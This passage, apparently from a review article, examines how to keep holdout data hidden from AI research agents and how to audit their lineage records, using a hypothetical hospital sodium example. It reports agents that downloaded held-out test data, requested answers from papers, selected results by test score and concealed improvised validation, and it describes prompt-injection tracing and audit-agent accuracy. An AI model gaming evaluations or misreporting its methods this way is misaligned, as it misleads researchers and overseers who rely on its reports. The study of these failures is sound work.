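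An unbroken hash chain can still leave out events, because hashing protects only what somebody recorded. Zhao argues that completeness has to be tested against a record the agent does not write. The hospitals could compare the agent's log with the data office's list of file requests. If the office sent holdout.csv to the agent's computer on 3 March and the agent's log doesn't show this, the log is incomplete and the holdout may have leaked.

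### Systems that use lineage to decide what to rerun

The logs described so far are for people to consult afterwards. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, make lineage part of how the work runs. Each step declares its inputs in advance, and the system computes an identity for it:

identity = hash(instructions for the step, its inputs, identities of the preceding steps)

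The system reuses a step's saved output unless the step's identity has changed, in which case it reruns that step and everything that depends on it. For example, if a researcher changes the replacement for missing sodium values from 139 to 138, the steps that fill in the values, compute the correlation and write the report all get new identities, but the split keeps its old one.

Rosen and Rosen, who work for the company ThruWire, tested this on a policy memo about telehealth, with three runs per method. After an irrelevant update about staff recruitment, their system left the memo untouched in every run, while ordinary agents always rewrote it and usually added material about recruitment. This is unsurprising, because only their system had the graph showing that the update was irrelevant. When a relevant criterion changed, every method updated the memo correctly, but only theirs kept the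 intermediate documents consistent with the memo. Their system took about twice as long.

Such a system makes it harder for a report to contain a number from an outdated script, as long as steps can read only the files they have declared. But automatic reruns are dangerous for a holdout test. If the agent edits sodium.py after a failure, the system would test the new version on the holdout, giving the agent a second attempt. The system should instead mark the old result as outdated and leave any new test to the custodian.

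### Why a rerun can give a different answer

Rerunning sodium.py on the same file, with the same software and seed, should give 0.11 again. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026), which presents a research workbench, reports a similar check in which a saved script reproduced two tables byte for byte.

Rerunning the whole agent will usually not reproduce its search. A language model normally picks each word partly at random. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero does not make the output fully repeatable in practice. Providers also update their models, and web pages change. Even a small early difference, such as plotting age before sodium, changes every later prompt.

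The record should therefore contain the model's actual responses, so that others can follow the original session without regenerating it. If the frozen analysis calls a model, for example to find patients described as confused in discharge notes, the custodian has to save its responses too. Saved states also let a team return to a point before a leak, as Queen and colleagues did with DiscoveryAgent.

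### What privacy keeps out of the shared record

A complete log of the hospital analysis is itself confidential. If the agent prints the first five rows of a table, five patients' records end up in the log and in the next prompt. The full log has to stay inside the secure environment, and outsiders can receive only part of it.

Publishing hashes instead of the contents works for large files but not for short values. A ten-digit patient number has at most 10 billion possibilities, few enough for a computer to hash them all and find the match. Adding a long secret string before hashing prevents this, and the data office can give the string to an auditor.

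A shared record should also show what is missing from it. When a user leaves a file out of an exported session, the workbench in *AIPOCH Open-Science* keeps the file's entry and marks the content as unavailable. It blocks some omissions because the same content also appears in evidence that the export must keep. It also distinguishes files that a user only attached to a conversation from files that the software opened.

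The hospitals could publish the steps, times, file hashes and number of attempts, and keep the prompts and outputs private. Outsiders could then check that the hashes match and that the freeze came before the test. Only someone with access to the full log could check whether the agent printed any rows from a withheld hospital.

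## Auditing the record to see whether the holdout stayed hidden

An auditor uses the lineage record to check whether any information from the withheld data reached the analysis before the freeze. The auditor can be a person, an ordinary program or another language model.

### Following the holdout forward

The basic check has four steps:

1. Mark the holdout and everything else that contains the same records, including backups and published copies.
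2. Mark every item that depends on a marked item, and repeat until there is nothing left to mark.
3. Remove a mark only after confirming that the item contains nothing from the holdout.
4. See whether the frozen analysis has a mark. If it does, the holdout was not hidden.

Suppose the hospital record had looked like this, with one extra file that the data office made before the split:

| Item | Made from | Date | Marked? |
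| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| raw.csv, all 30 hospitals | Hospital systems | 1 March | Yes |
| code_rates.csv, the readmission rate for each diagnosis | raw.csv | 1 March | Yes |
| search.csv, 20 hospitals | raw.csv | 2 March | No, after a check |
| holdout.csv, 10 hospitals | raw.csv | 2 March | Yes |
| features.csv, search records with the rates added | search.csv, code_rates.csv | 3 March | Yes |
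| sodium.py, frozen on 5 March | features.csv | 4 March | Yes |
| results.csv | holdout.csv, sodium.py | 6 March | Yes, but after the freeze |

Information from the ten withheld hospitals reached the agent before the freeze. Their records are in raw.csv as well as holdout.csv, and tracing raw.csv forward leads through the cached rates and features.csv to sodium.py. An auditor who traces only holdout.csv would miss this, because that file leads only to results.csv, as it should.

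Without step 3, every analysis would fail the check, because search.csv also comes from raw.csv. The data office can remove the mark from search.csv by confirming that the file has no rows from the ten hospitals. It can't do this for code_rates.csv, because each rate in that file is an average over all 30 hospitals.

The graph shows that a route exists, but not how much information passed along it. Average readmission rates by diagnosis probably reveal very little about sodium, but the problem is easy to fix if the audit comes before the test. The data office recomputes the rates from search.csv, and the agent starts again from its state on 2 March. The holdout is still usable because nobody has seen a score. After the test, the researcher knows the result, so a repeat would no longer count as a first test.

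The graph has to include the agent's prompts and notes as well as its files. Once a language model has read a marked file, the contents normally stay in its input, so whatever it writes later in that session needs a mark too. Security researchers trace untrusted text through agents in a similar way. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) includes a benchmark of 400 cases. In half of them, text from an attacker reaches or influences a later action, such as running code. The agent may copy the text, restate it over several steps, let it affect a choice without repeating it, or store it and use it in another session. If the text comes from a holdout, searching the logs for withheld values would catch only the copying.

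Text searches also raise false alarms. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, uses a deliberately oversensitive scan of files, model calls and event logs to look for leaked answers. The scan produced 348 hits across seven tasks. A person read them all and found no real leak. Some hits came from the phrase "ground truth", which agents used for test cases they had invented themselves.

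*LeakBench* (2026), which audits agents that build clinical risk models, has a leakage check that "fails closed", so a model does not pass if provenance is missing. By the same rule, code_rates.csv gets a mark if a missing link means that nobody knows how it was made.

For public data, the hardest step is the first, listing every copy of the holdout. *Glasseek* (2026), a study of web-research agents, describes a model that came across a paper containing the answer to its test question and then requested the "ground truth answer" from the PDF. In another case, a published log of a different agent's session revealed both the answer and how to reach it. Papers and logs like these count as copies of the holdout, and probably no one could list them all.

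### The downloaded test data in DiscoveryAgent

Queen and colleagues found a leak of this kind in their own system. The task came from ProteinGym, a public collection of experiments that measure how changes to a protein affect its function. DiscoveryAgent received 555,501 measured protein variants and had to build a model that predicts the effects of 140,810 others. It worked without a scientist's guidance, testing one hypothesis in each numbered round, and had instructions to avoid the test data.

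In one round, the agent used cached predictions of the variants' effects. An *audit agent*, a language model that can search the saved record without changing it, traced the cached file to a download of the held-out test data and identified the round in which the download took place. Using cached predictions is not suspicious in itself, because combining the predictions of existing models is a reasonable approach to this task. DiscoveryAgent labels each saved version of its code with the round and step, which makes this kind of tracing much easier.

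The team restored the state from the end of Round 5, blocked known sources of the benchmark's results, isolated the system's files more strictly, and resumed at Round 6. Audit agents then checked the later rounds and a separate run steered by a scientist, and found no further access to the test data. On the held-out variants, the model from the resumed run ranked third of 113 methods and the model from the steered run ranked second.

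Going back like this is possible only because the agent's knowledge of the download was in files and saved conversations. It does not help if the people steering the agent have already studied the contaminated results. That was less of a concern in this run because the agent chose its own hypotheses.

Queen and colleagues excluded Kosmos from the protein comparison because it had retrieved ProteinGym's labels and scores from the internet. They had used Kosmos through its developer's online service, so they presumably could not restore it to an earlier state and tighten its access, as they had done with their own system.

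### Choosing experiments by their test scores

An agent can misuse test data without training on it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning projects from the first idea to the finished paper. They invented a task so that the language models could not have seen it in training. The systems had to work out a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes.

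To detect peeking, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would then score 80% or 70%, and a model that scored well above this limit might have seen the flipped labels. They ran each system 20 times. Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit once, with 71%, and The AI Scientist v2 exceeded it five times, including three scores of 100%.

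Neither system had looked at the holdout. The code and logs showed that they had instead tested their models on part of the data or on data they had made up, which they did not always disclose in their papers. The trap showed which runs to inspect, but somebody had to read the code to find out what had gone wrong.

The second experiment did find a leak. Both systems run several experiments and have a selection step that decides which one to pursue or report. Luo and colleagues gave this step five projects, ranked in the same order by training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best project on the training and validation data appeared to be the worst on the test data. If the selection step ignored test scores, its choices would stay the same. The table shows how often it chose the best and worst projects in 200 trials:

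| System and test scores | Chose the best on training and validation data | Chose the worst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent Laboratory, original scores | 78.5% | 1.0% |
| Agent Laboratory, reversed scores | 43.5% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, original scores | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, reversed scores | 31.5% | 49.0% |

Both systems therefore chose results partly by test score, and The AI Scientist v2 did so more strongly. An auditor who checked only whether the training code had opened the test file would have missed this. Scores carry information about the holdout, so they need marks too, and the auditor has to follow them into the step that selects the result.

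### How often auditors find what is wrong

A long agent session leaves more logs than a person can read, so in practice a language model has to do much of the auditing. Luo and colleagues tested how much access to the logs and code helps such an auditor. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault, and asked a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to identify which ones did. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code.

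For data leakage, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%. The auditor found 83% of the leaks, which the researchers had inserted by hand, but also flagged 22% of the sound projects. If 5 out of 100 real projects had a leak, this auditor would find about 4 of them and raise about 21 false alarms, so an alarm would only be a reason to look at the code.

Queen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with newer models. They extracted 50 claims from each of three reports on classifying variable stars, written by DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos and an ordinary coding agent. They falsified 25 claims in each report, for example by changing a number, removing a caveat or describing a validation that never took place. A language model was asked to identify the false claims, and the researchers repeated this with five different selections of claims.

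The auditor's score was F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flagged claims that were false and R is the share of false claims that were flagged. On DiscoveryAgent's report, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with the report alone. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the model probably flagged very few without the record.

Half of the claims in this test were false, a larger share than one would hope to find in practice. If precision and recall were both 0.965, the auditor wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the true claims. At the same rates, in a report with only 2 false claims out of 50, it would on average catch 1.9 of them and wrongly flag 1.7 true claims, so only about half of its flags would be right.

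The auditors did worse on the other two systems' records, which were less organised. In the Kosmos report, the researchers had raised a coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only 3 of 6 auditors noticed, because the relevant summary only pointed to the file containing the true value. In the coding agent's report, the researchers had deleted a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this, although the evidence was in the logs, scattered across several experiments. An audit of a holdout most needs to catch this kind of error, so it is worth linking every evaluation to its data during the work.

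In a small study, eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to find errors in a paper containing 36 planted ones. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the full record and an audit agent.

| Average per person | Paper and code | Record and audit agent added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Different planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The difference is large, but the first group was not allowed to use any AI tools, so the study can't separate the benefit of the record from the benefit of having an AI assistant. Even the second group found only about a tenth of the planted errors.

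Language models used as auditors are improving quickly, at least at finding single errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many known errors they detect in papers that evaluate economic policies. The first reasoning models, about 18 months earlier, found around 30%. In February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July one model found 99%. But the models detect errors less well when a paper contains several, and their stated confidence is too unreliable to use for deciding which papers a person can skip.

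A figure like 99% is also hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) shows how much detection and false alarms can both depend on the setup. When the instructions for checking scientific code focused on the step under review instead of the whole problem, false alarms fell from 68.7% to 36.0% of correct programs, but detection of defective programs also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

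Dong also compared a language model with ordinary software that checks whether each number in a report matches its source. The software caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their results files or logs, but none of the 25 in which the report, results file and log all contained the same wrong number. The language model flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the result from the code.

A leaked holdout can look just like those 25 cases, because the reported score matches the score in the log. An auditor can't detect the leak by matching numbers to files alone, and also has to understand what the code did with the data.

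Language models, by contrast, can miss faults in the data itself. When Dong planted faults in data tables of 120 rows, the model missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 with a shuffled outcome column. A program should therefore check for records that appear on both sides of the holdout split, and a language model should read the scripts and prompts.

An auditor's missed errors are easy to overlook when its alarms are nearly always right. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues had two coding agents look for mismatches between AI-written papers and their code, and asked human experts to check each alarm. On the same 30 papers, the experts confirmed 142 of Claude Code's 144 alarms (98.6%) and 270 of Codex's 337 (80.1%). Claude Code was more precise, but it must have missed at least 128 of the confirmed mismatches that Codex found, assuming both agents divided the papers into claims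 in the same way.

The hospitals can test their auditor before relying on it. The data office could make ten copies of the lineage record, plant a different leak in each, and mix them with clean copies it has checked carefully. If the auditor finds all ten leaks, the 95% interval for its detection rate is 69% to 100%. Somebody should also read every alarm the auditor raises on the clean copies. In one of Dong's experiments, the language model flagged 12 of 74 supposedly clean items, and 8 of those alarms pointed to real mistakes Dong had made in preparing the items.

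### What the model learned in training

A complete record of the agent's session can still omit information the language model absorbed in training. Shin's forecasting agent had no holdout data in its folder, but it searched in 2026, after people had been writing about most of the holdout period for years. A model trained on text about the euro area economy's collapse in 2020 and later rebound may be more likely to choose methods that cope well with such swings. Shin therefore calls the holdout results "a guardrail rather than proof".

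The model can use findings from studies elsewhere that low sodium goes with readmission, as a doctor would, and the ten withheld hospitals still provide an independent test. The holdout has leaked if the model's training data included a result computed from those hospitals' own records, because the choice of sodium then already depends on the holdout.

Reading papers during the search can have the same effect. *ASIA* (2026) describes an agent that builds mathematical models of physical systems from measurements. The paper acknowledges that published results, which usually come from test datasets, can guide the agent's choice of method. The agent may therefore favour a method because it did well on the same data that will later be used to test it.

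Several remedies help, to different degrees.

*Later data*, from after the model's release, is the strongest remedy, but it takes time to collect. A new holdout as long as Shin's would take nine years, but a hospital group that sees thousands of patients a year could have a new holdout in months.

*Altered data* can prevent the model from recognising a dataset. The custodian can rename columns and hospitals or shift dates, as Gunsilius and colleagues did to disguise the minimum-wage data. This works less well when the pattern is famous, because a growth series with a sharp fall and rebound still looks like 2020 after its dates are shifted.

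Researchers can write new benchmark questions of the same kind. Ding and colleagues cite a re-created mathematics benchmark on which models' accuracy dropped by up to 8%. A new benchmark can measure the agent's ability, but rewriting the hospital records would change the facts the researcher wants to test.

*Simulated data* avoids the problem entirely if the custodian draws the true answers at random, but it can test only the agent's method.

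*Tests of recall* are meant to show what the model remembers. One method checks the probabilities the model gives to the least likely words in a text. If even those are fairly high, the model probably saw the text in training. Another method hides part of a test item and asks the model to fill it in. Ding and colleagues call such tests "noisy and contested".

For the hospitals, the data office could ask the model for the readmission rates of the withheld hospitals without giving it any files. Several precise, correct answers would be strong evidence that the model had memorised the data. Wrong answers would be much weaker evidence that it had not, because data may influence a model that cannot reproduce it. Any test that gives withheld records to the model must take place in a separate session under the data office's control, because otherwise the test would leak them.

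### Hints from people who know the holdout

The record can contain every instruction a researcher gave the agent, but not why the researcher gave it. An instruction such as "Look more closely at sodium" reads the same whether the researcher got the idea from a textbook or from the withheld data.

People can also pass on information unintentionally. In *ASIA*, the researchers logged test scores to monitor progress, although the agent was not allowed to use them. They acknowledge that the scores may still have influenced the agent's reasoning, and that test results can sway even careful researchers when they decide whether a model is good enough.

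An auditor can check that the custodian's role stayed separate by comparing the list of people who opened the holdout with the list of those who wrote instructions for the agent. Nobody should be on both. When a scientist steers DiscoveryAgent, the system saves the chosen hypothesis and any guidance for each round, so the auditor can read what the scientist told it. It also helps if the researcher records the reason for each new direction when choosing it.

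These measures cover recorded access and written instructions, but they can't rule out a conversation between someone at the data office and someone who steers the agent. Testing on patients discharged after the freeze would also address this risk.

### Steps missing from the record

Luo and colleagues note that their methods may not detect misuse that never appears in the logs. The outside records described earlier, such as the data office's list of file requests, can reveal some gaps in the logs, but only for access that went through the data office's systems. If a researcher copied raw.csv to a laptop last year, the copying would not appear in the agent's log or in this year's request list.

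The audit report should therefore distinguish between a route that was closed and one that merely shows no sign of use. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), which examines public rankings of agents, rates each possible route as open, partial, closed or unknown. It treats an open route as an opportunity for a leak, not as evidence that one occurred, and does not combine the ratings into a single score. For the sodium claim, such a report might look like this:

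| Route | Rating | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files, prompts and scores | Closed | No marked item reaches sodium.py, and the data office's request list agrees with the agent's log |
| Web access during the search | Closed | The agent's computer had no connection |
| Model memory | Partial | The records are unpublished, but two of the withheld hospitals took part in an earlier published study |
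| Hints from people | Unknown | The researcher worked with an older copy of the raw file two years ago |

The auditor could repeat the test without the two hospitals from the published study, though it would have less statistical power. The auditor cannot tell from the logs whether the researcher remembered something from the old file, so the hospitals would have to test the claim on new patients.

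## What a passed test does not show

Suppose the hospitals do test the sodium claim on new patients, it passes, and an auditor finds no leak. Chance and leaks are now unlikely explanations for the result, but the claim can still be wrong. The same hospitals recorded the new patients' data in the same way, so an error in how they record data affects both the search data and the holdout.

### Errors that repeat in every hospital

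The hospitals want to know which patients return unexpectedly. Suppose their software also counts planned visits, such as an overnight stay for chemotherapy, as readmissions. Cancer patients often have low sodium. Suppose 15% of patients return unexpectedly, regardless of their sodium, and another 12% of patients with low sodium and 2% of the others return for planned treatment. The recorded readmission rates are then 27% and 17%. If a fifth of patients have low sodium, the correlation between low sodium and recorded readmission is about 0.10, although sodium is unrelated to unexpected returns.

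A finding that arose by chance passes a test on new records 2.5% of the time. This erroneous finding passes on ten withheld hospitals 52% of the time, as often as a real relationship of the same size. A larger holdout makes the error more convincing, because with 2,000 independent records it would pass 99% of the time.

Recording errors like this one lower the share of true findings among those that pass. In the earlier example of 100 frozen findings, 20 were true, and 84% of those that passed were true. That calculation treated all 80 false findings as due to chance. If ten of them come from recording errors instead, about five of the ten pass, and the share of true findings among the passes drops to 60%. A holdout large enough to detect 99% of the true findings would raise that share only to 63%.

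The number of measurements can create a false pattern too. Suppose the sodium column contains each patient's lowest value during the stay. Every patient's sodium averages 139 millimoles per litre, and single readings vary independently around that with a standard deviation of 3. The expected value in the column is 139 for a patient with one blood test, but about 135, the usual lower limit of the normal range, for a patient with seven. Sicker patients are tested more often and are also more likely to return. Low sodium will therefore be associated with readmission in every hospital, even though all patients have the same average sodium.

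Comparing hospitals reveals a recording error only if some of them don't share it. *LeakBench* drew its clinical data from 14 Chinese hospitals and excluded two whose recorded death rates were implausibly low. If all 14 had missed deaths in the same way, none would have stood out.

### Measurements taken after the outcome

If the software exports each patient's *most recent* sodium value, a readmitted patient's value comes from the blood test at readmission, when the patient was ill again. That value may predict readmission very well, but nobody could have known it at discharge.

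Agents readily choose such variables. One task in *LeakBench* was to predict, at admission, who would die in hospital. The available columns included some filled in after admission, such as length of stay, procedures and later complications. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash each used at least one late column in all ten runs. When the instructions said that the model had to work at admission, neither used one in any of ten runs. A simple program with no language model, which keeps any variable that improves the score, also picked the late columns, so the incentive to use them comes from the score.

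The sealed test does not correct this. On simulated hospital records, a simple baseline model that used columns filled in after admission, such as length of stay, scored 0.45 on a measure of how well it picks out the patients who die. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, and guessing would score about 0.08. Refitted without those columns, the model scored 0.27. The sealed records also contained length of stay, so the test gave a higher score to a model that no doctor could use on the day of admission.

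An instruction may not be enough, since two older models in the same study often ignored it. A lineage record allows a more reliable check. *LeakBench* records when each column's value became available, and treats a derived column as late if any of its sources is late. This works even if an agent has hidden the length of stay in a column called "risk score".

People make the same mistake. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a popular dataset about telephone customers, cites Kapoor and Narayanan's count of 294 papers in 17 fields with some form of leakage. One recurring form is the use of variables recorded after the outcome.

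Agents may make this mistake routinely. SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026) describes an October 2026 study of 220 data-science tasks, in which most of the agents' solutions had at least one methodological fault, such as leakage or improper validation. Stronger models and more elaborate software around them did not prevent these faults. Leakage was associated with higher reported accuracy, so choosing the solution with the highest reported accuracy may mean choosing one with leakage. SnipVote's summary is short, AI-written and gives no exact rates, so it's hard to say how large the problem was.

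A holdout does catch some of these leaks. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), agents built prediction models and stated the scores they expected them to get. In 28 runs, the agent validated its model on randomly chosen time periods. Neighbouring periods had nearly identical data and overlapping outcomes, so the validation was far too easy. In 26 of these runs, the expected score was more than 0.2 above the actual score. When the instructions required a gap between training and validation periods, no expected score was more than 0.049 too high.

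A hidden holdout test can reveal a leak only if the holdout doesn't share it. Overlap between the agent's own training and validation data doesn't help on a separate holdout, so the score falls, revealing the error. But a column whose values would not be available at prediction time is in the holdout too, so the score stays high.

### Four claims that one pass can seem to support

A report on the sodium result could easily slide from the first of these claims to the last within a paragraph:

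| Claim | Sodium example | Support from a pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The pattern repeats in this source | Low recorded sodium goes with recorded readmission in new patients at these hospitals | Strong, if the holdout was hidden and large enough |
| It holds elsewhere | The same is true in other hospitals | Moderate if the custodian withheld whole hospitals, weak otherwise |
| It is causal | Raising sodium would prevent readmissions | Weak, because a pass makes chance unlikely but leaves other explanations open |
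| The written interpretation is right | Hospitals discharge patients with low sodium too early | Almost none |

A model can be much more accurate under conditions it was trained on than under new ones. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) re-examined models that use pressure signals to classify pipelines carrying gas and liquid as having no leak, one leak or two. Accuracy was 93.3% under flow conditions included in training and 59.1% under a condition that was not. The model would have passed a holdout test drawn only from the familiar conditions.

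A causal claim rests on assumptions about how the data arose, and Fa and Culjak point out that the correlations behind the claim cannot test them. An agent's persuasive causal argument is not much help either. *CausalDS* (2026) included some questions that agents could answer from a description of the causes alone, and others that required the data. On its harder exam, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked near the top on the first kind and among the worst on the second. An agent can evidently explain correctly which variables to adjust for and still get the estimate wrong.

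The interpretation can be wrong even when the number is right. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that tried to reproduce a published method for classifying noisy signals. The agent simulated its own data, giving each class a characteristic curve and adding noise. It then fitted the same type of curve to the noisy signals, and accuracy rose from 40% to 68.8%. This gain of 28.8 percentage points exactly matched the one in the original paper, which the agent took as confirmation that a cleaner input matters most.

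The curve fitting recovered the parameters that defined each class, so it put the answer into the input. Tests on any number of new signals from the same simulation would have shown the same gain.

### Opposite conclusions that can both pass

Human experts often reach different conclusions from the same data. When 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, only 20 found significant evidence that they do. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) repeated this kind of study with AI agents, running almost 5,000 analyses with four language models on the referee data and two other datasets. For each dataset, all the agents received the same hypothesis and quantity to estimate, but they had different personas, or instructions about what attitude to take.

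The most sceptical persona was told that the hypothesis was implausible, and the most eager was encouraged to try analyses until something supported it. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between them by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible had a modest effect, so most of the gap came from asking for support. A separate AI auditor rejected 57% of the most eager persona's runs and 21% of the most sceptical persona's. Conclusions still shifted with the persona among the runs the auditor approved.

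Another 2026 experiment compared agents with 42 human teams that had all analysed the same immigration dataset. The human teams' estimates differed according to their political views, and agents with matching personas reproduced 72% of that gap. Of the agents' reports, 86% passed review by AI and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts.

Would a holdout settle such disputes? It would help where an agent had picked an estimate that chance had inflated, because that estimate would shrink. But two opposing analyses can both pass if they estimate different quantities. Take 1,000 hospital patients, 300 of whom have heart failure, with these readmission rates:

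| | Low sodium | Normal sodium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heart failure | 35% of 150 patients | 35% of 150 patients |
| No heart failure | 12% of 70 patients | 12% of 630 patients |
| Everyone | 28% of 220 patients | 16% of 780 patients |

One agent compares all patients and concludes that low sodium predicts readmission, while another compares patients with the same diagnosis and concludes that it doesn't. A large enough holdout will confirm both conclusions, because each is right about the quantity the agent estimated. The first is useful if the hospital has only blood results and wants to know which patients to call after discharge, but if the hospital already knows who has heart failure, sodium doesn't improve the prediction.

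The frozen claim should therefore specify the quantity, including which variables the analysis adjusts for. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu fixed the quantity to exclude this kind of apparent disagreement, but the agents still disagreed. This is probably partly because a phrase like "adjusted difference in risk", which they used for the referee data, doesn't specify which variables to adjust for.

### Accurate numbers from 936 agents

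*A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, November 2026) reports the largest test so far of agents working as scientists. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them (Maier, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, 2026). Other agents audited headline findings by recomputing them from the saved files, and reproduced every claim they tested.

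A lineage record can hardly be better than that, but the conclusions were much less reliable than the numbers. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed.

In the hospital example, a correlation of 0.03 between urea and readmission in the ten withheld hospitals would be inconclusive. It would not support the conclusion that urea is unrelated to readmission, even though an auditor could trace the 0.03 to the right file.

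Some agents also misunderstood what they had measured. In one case, they plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. In another, an agent audited its own submission, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew it. Its accuracy was 91.7% with the leak and 64.6% without it, and the 64.6% was not significant. Recomputing the accuracy from the output files would not have revealed the leak, because the result would still have been 91.7%.

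Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. Maier adds that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replication. Papers from the other 34 did not differ significantly from human ones.

The agents' own reviewers did poorly when they read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because these disclosed the limitation. One editor then turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones in 24 of 120. The editor tested only points that a referee had already raised, so these rates don't apply to the studies as a whole.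 Still, a second analysis overturned many conclusions whose numbers were fully traceable.

Agents seem to have particular trouble stopping when the evidence is bad. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives agents multi-stage analyses in which a faulty result at one stage should halt the next. Experts read a sample of the final reports and judged 75% of them correct when the agent should have continued, but only 50% when it should have stopped. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also cite work in which research agents defended explanations that their own data contradicted.

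### The case for experiments that could refute a claim

Fa and Culjak think more analysis of existing data cannot solve this problem. When an agent writes software, it can run the program, and each failed test rules out a wrong version. An agent that analyses existing data cannot test its conclusions on the thing it studies. Each analysis of the same records adds another plausible explanation without ruling out the old ones. They think an agent's finding should count as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

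They also want every observational claim to come with the best available attempt to refute it. Researchers used to skip such attempts because they took time, but an agent that can produce an analysis with little time or effort can produce a refutation just as easily. Journals could require a package that runs, and reviewers could use their own agents to try to refute the main claim.

A system called POPPER already does part of this. It designs a sequence of statistical tests that could refute a hypothesis, and combines their results while controlling the false-positive rate. According to Fa and Culjak, it performed about as well as bioinformaticians with PhDs and took a fraction of the time. But POPPER tests hypotheses on existing databases. If the hospitals' records count chemotherapy visits as readmissions, every test that POPPER runs on them will repeat that mistake. Fa and Culjak therefore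 want agents to design new experiments as well.

The sodium claim would need a randomised trial in which doctors correct low sodium in half the patients. Detecting a fall in readmissions from 28% to 23% with 80% power would take about 2,400 patients with low sodium. A holdout test on existing records takes a few minutes of computing and requires withholding some data from the agent.

The best argument for keeping holdouts, even if one accepts everything Fa and Culjak say, is that they remove one common error, the pattern that exists only by chance, before anyone pays for a trial. About 12 of the 100 frozen findings in the earlier example passed. Trials of 2,400 patients each would need 240,000 patients for all 100 findings, but about 30,000 for the 12. However, roughly half of the true findings never reach a trial, so a small holdout may be too strict a filter when missing a real effect would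 have serious consequences.

Experiments still need the other precautions. An agent that analyses a trial with 20 outcomes can search through them for a favourable one, so someone still has to freeze the analysis plan first.

Many claims will never be tested by experiment, because nobody can assign heart failure or a recession at random. Fa and Culjak expect the problem to be short-lived because they think agents will gain control of automated laboratories. That is plausible for claims about cell cultures, but automated laboratories would not help test claims about hospital readmissions or minimum wages.

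### Which check answers which gap

| Possible problem | Check | For the sodium claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The pattern is particular to these hospitals | Other sites | Run the frozen script at hospitals with different record software |
| The answer depends on the analyst's choices | Alternative analyses | Give many agents the same precisely defined question and report the spread |
| The records create the pattern | Negative controls | Test whether sodium "predicts" something it cannot affect |
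| The link is not causal | A new experiment | Correct low sodium in a random half of patients |
| The definition or the wording is wrong | Expert review | Have a clinician read patients' files and the conclusion |

Results from other sites should be reported hospital by hospital. *LeakBench* requires this because one pooled figure can hide a hospital where a model does far worse.

One proposal from the experiment with 42 human teams is to let agents sample many plausible analyses of the same question, then estimate the probability that such an analysis would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. Of the human analyses, 13.5% were in the most extreme 5% of the range, which suggests that some teams had selected their results. The estimate depends on which analyses the agents consider plausible, and agents built on similar models may share blind spots.

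A *negative control* is a test in which the true effect must be zero but the suspected error would still be present. For example, a patient's sodium level at discharge cannot cause a hospital stay in the year before. If low sodium is linked to earlier stays about as strongly as to later ones, the likely explanation is a lasting difference between patients, such as a chronic illness, or how hospitals test and record patients.

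*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, by Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, proposes two similar quick checks for the agent, which use small, reasonable changes to test whether it can tell signal from noise. These can expose an agent that finds patterns everywhere. They would probably not reveal the chemotherapy problem, because the link between sodium and *recorded* readmission is a genuine signal.

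Expert review works best when the experts see more than the finished paper. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that an assessment of 135 papers written by agents found integrity defects in 114 of them, and that none met all the criteria scientists had set. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that most of these failures involved work the agent had never done or numbers that contradicted its own records, which a reader of the paper alone could easily miss.

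For the hospitals, the quickest useful review may be to have a clinician read the files of 50 patients recorded as readmitted. At the rates in the chemotherapy example, about ten of the 50 readmissions would be planned visits, and the clinician could notice that in an afternoon.
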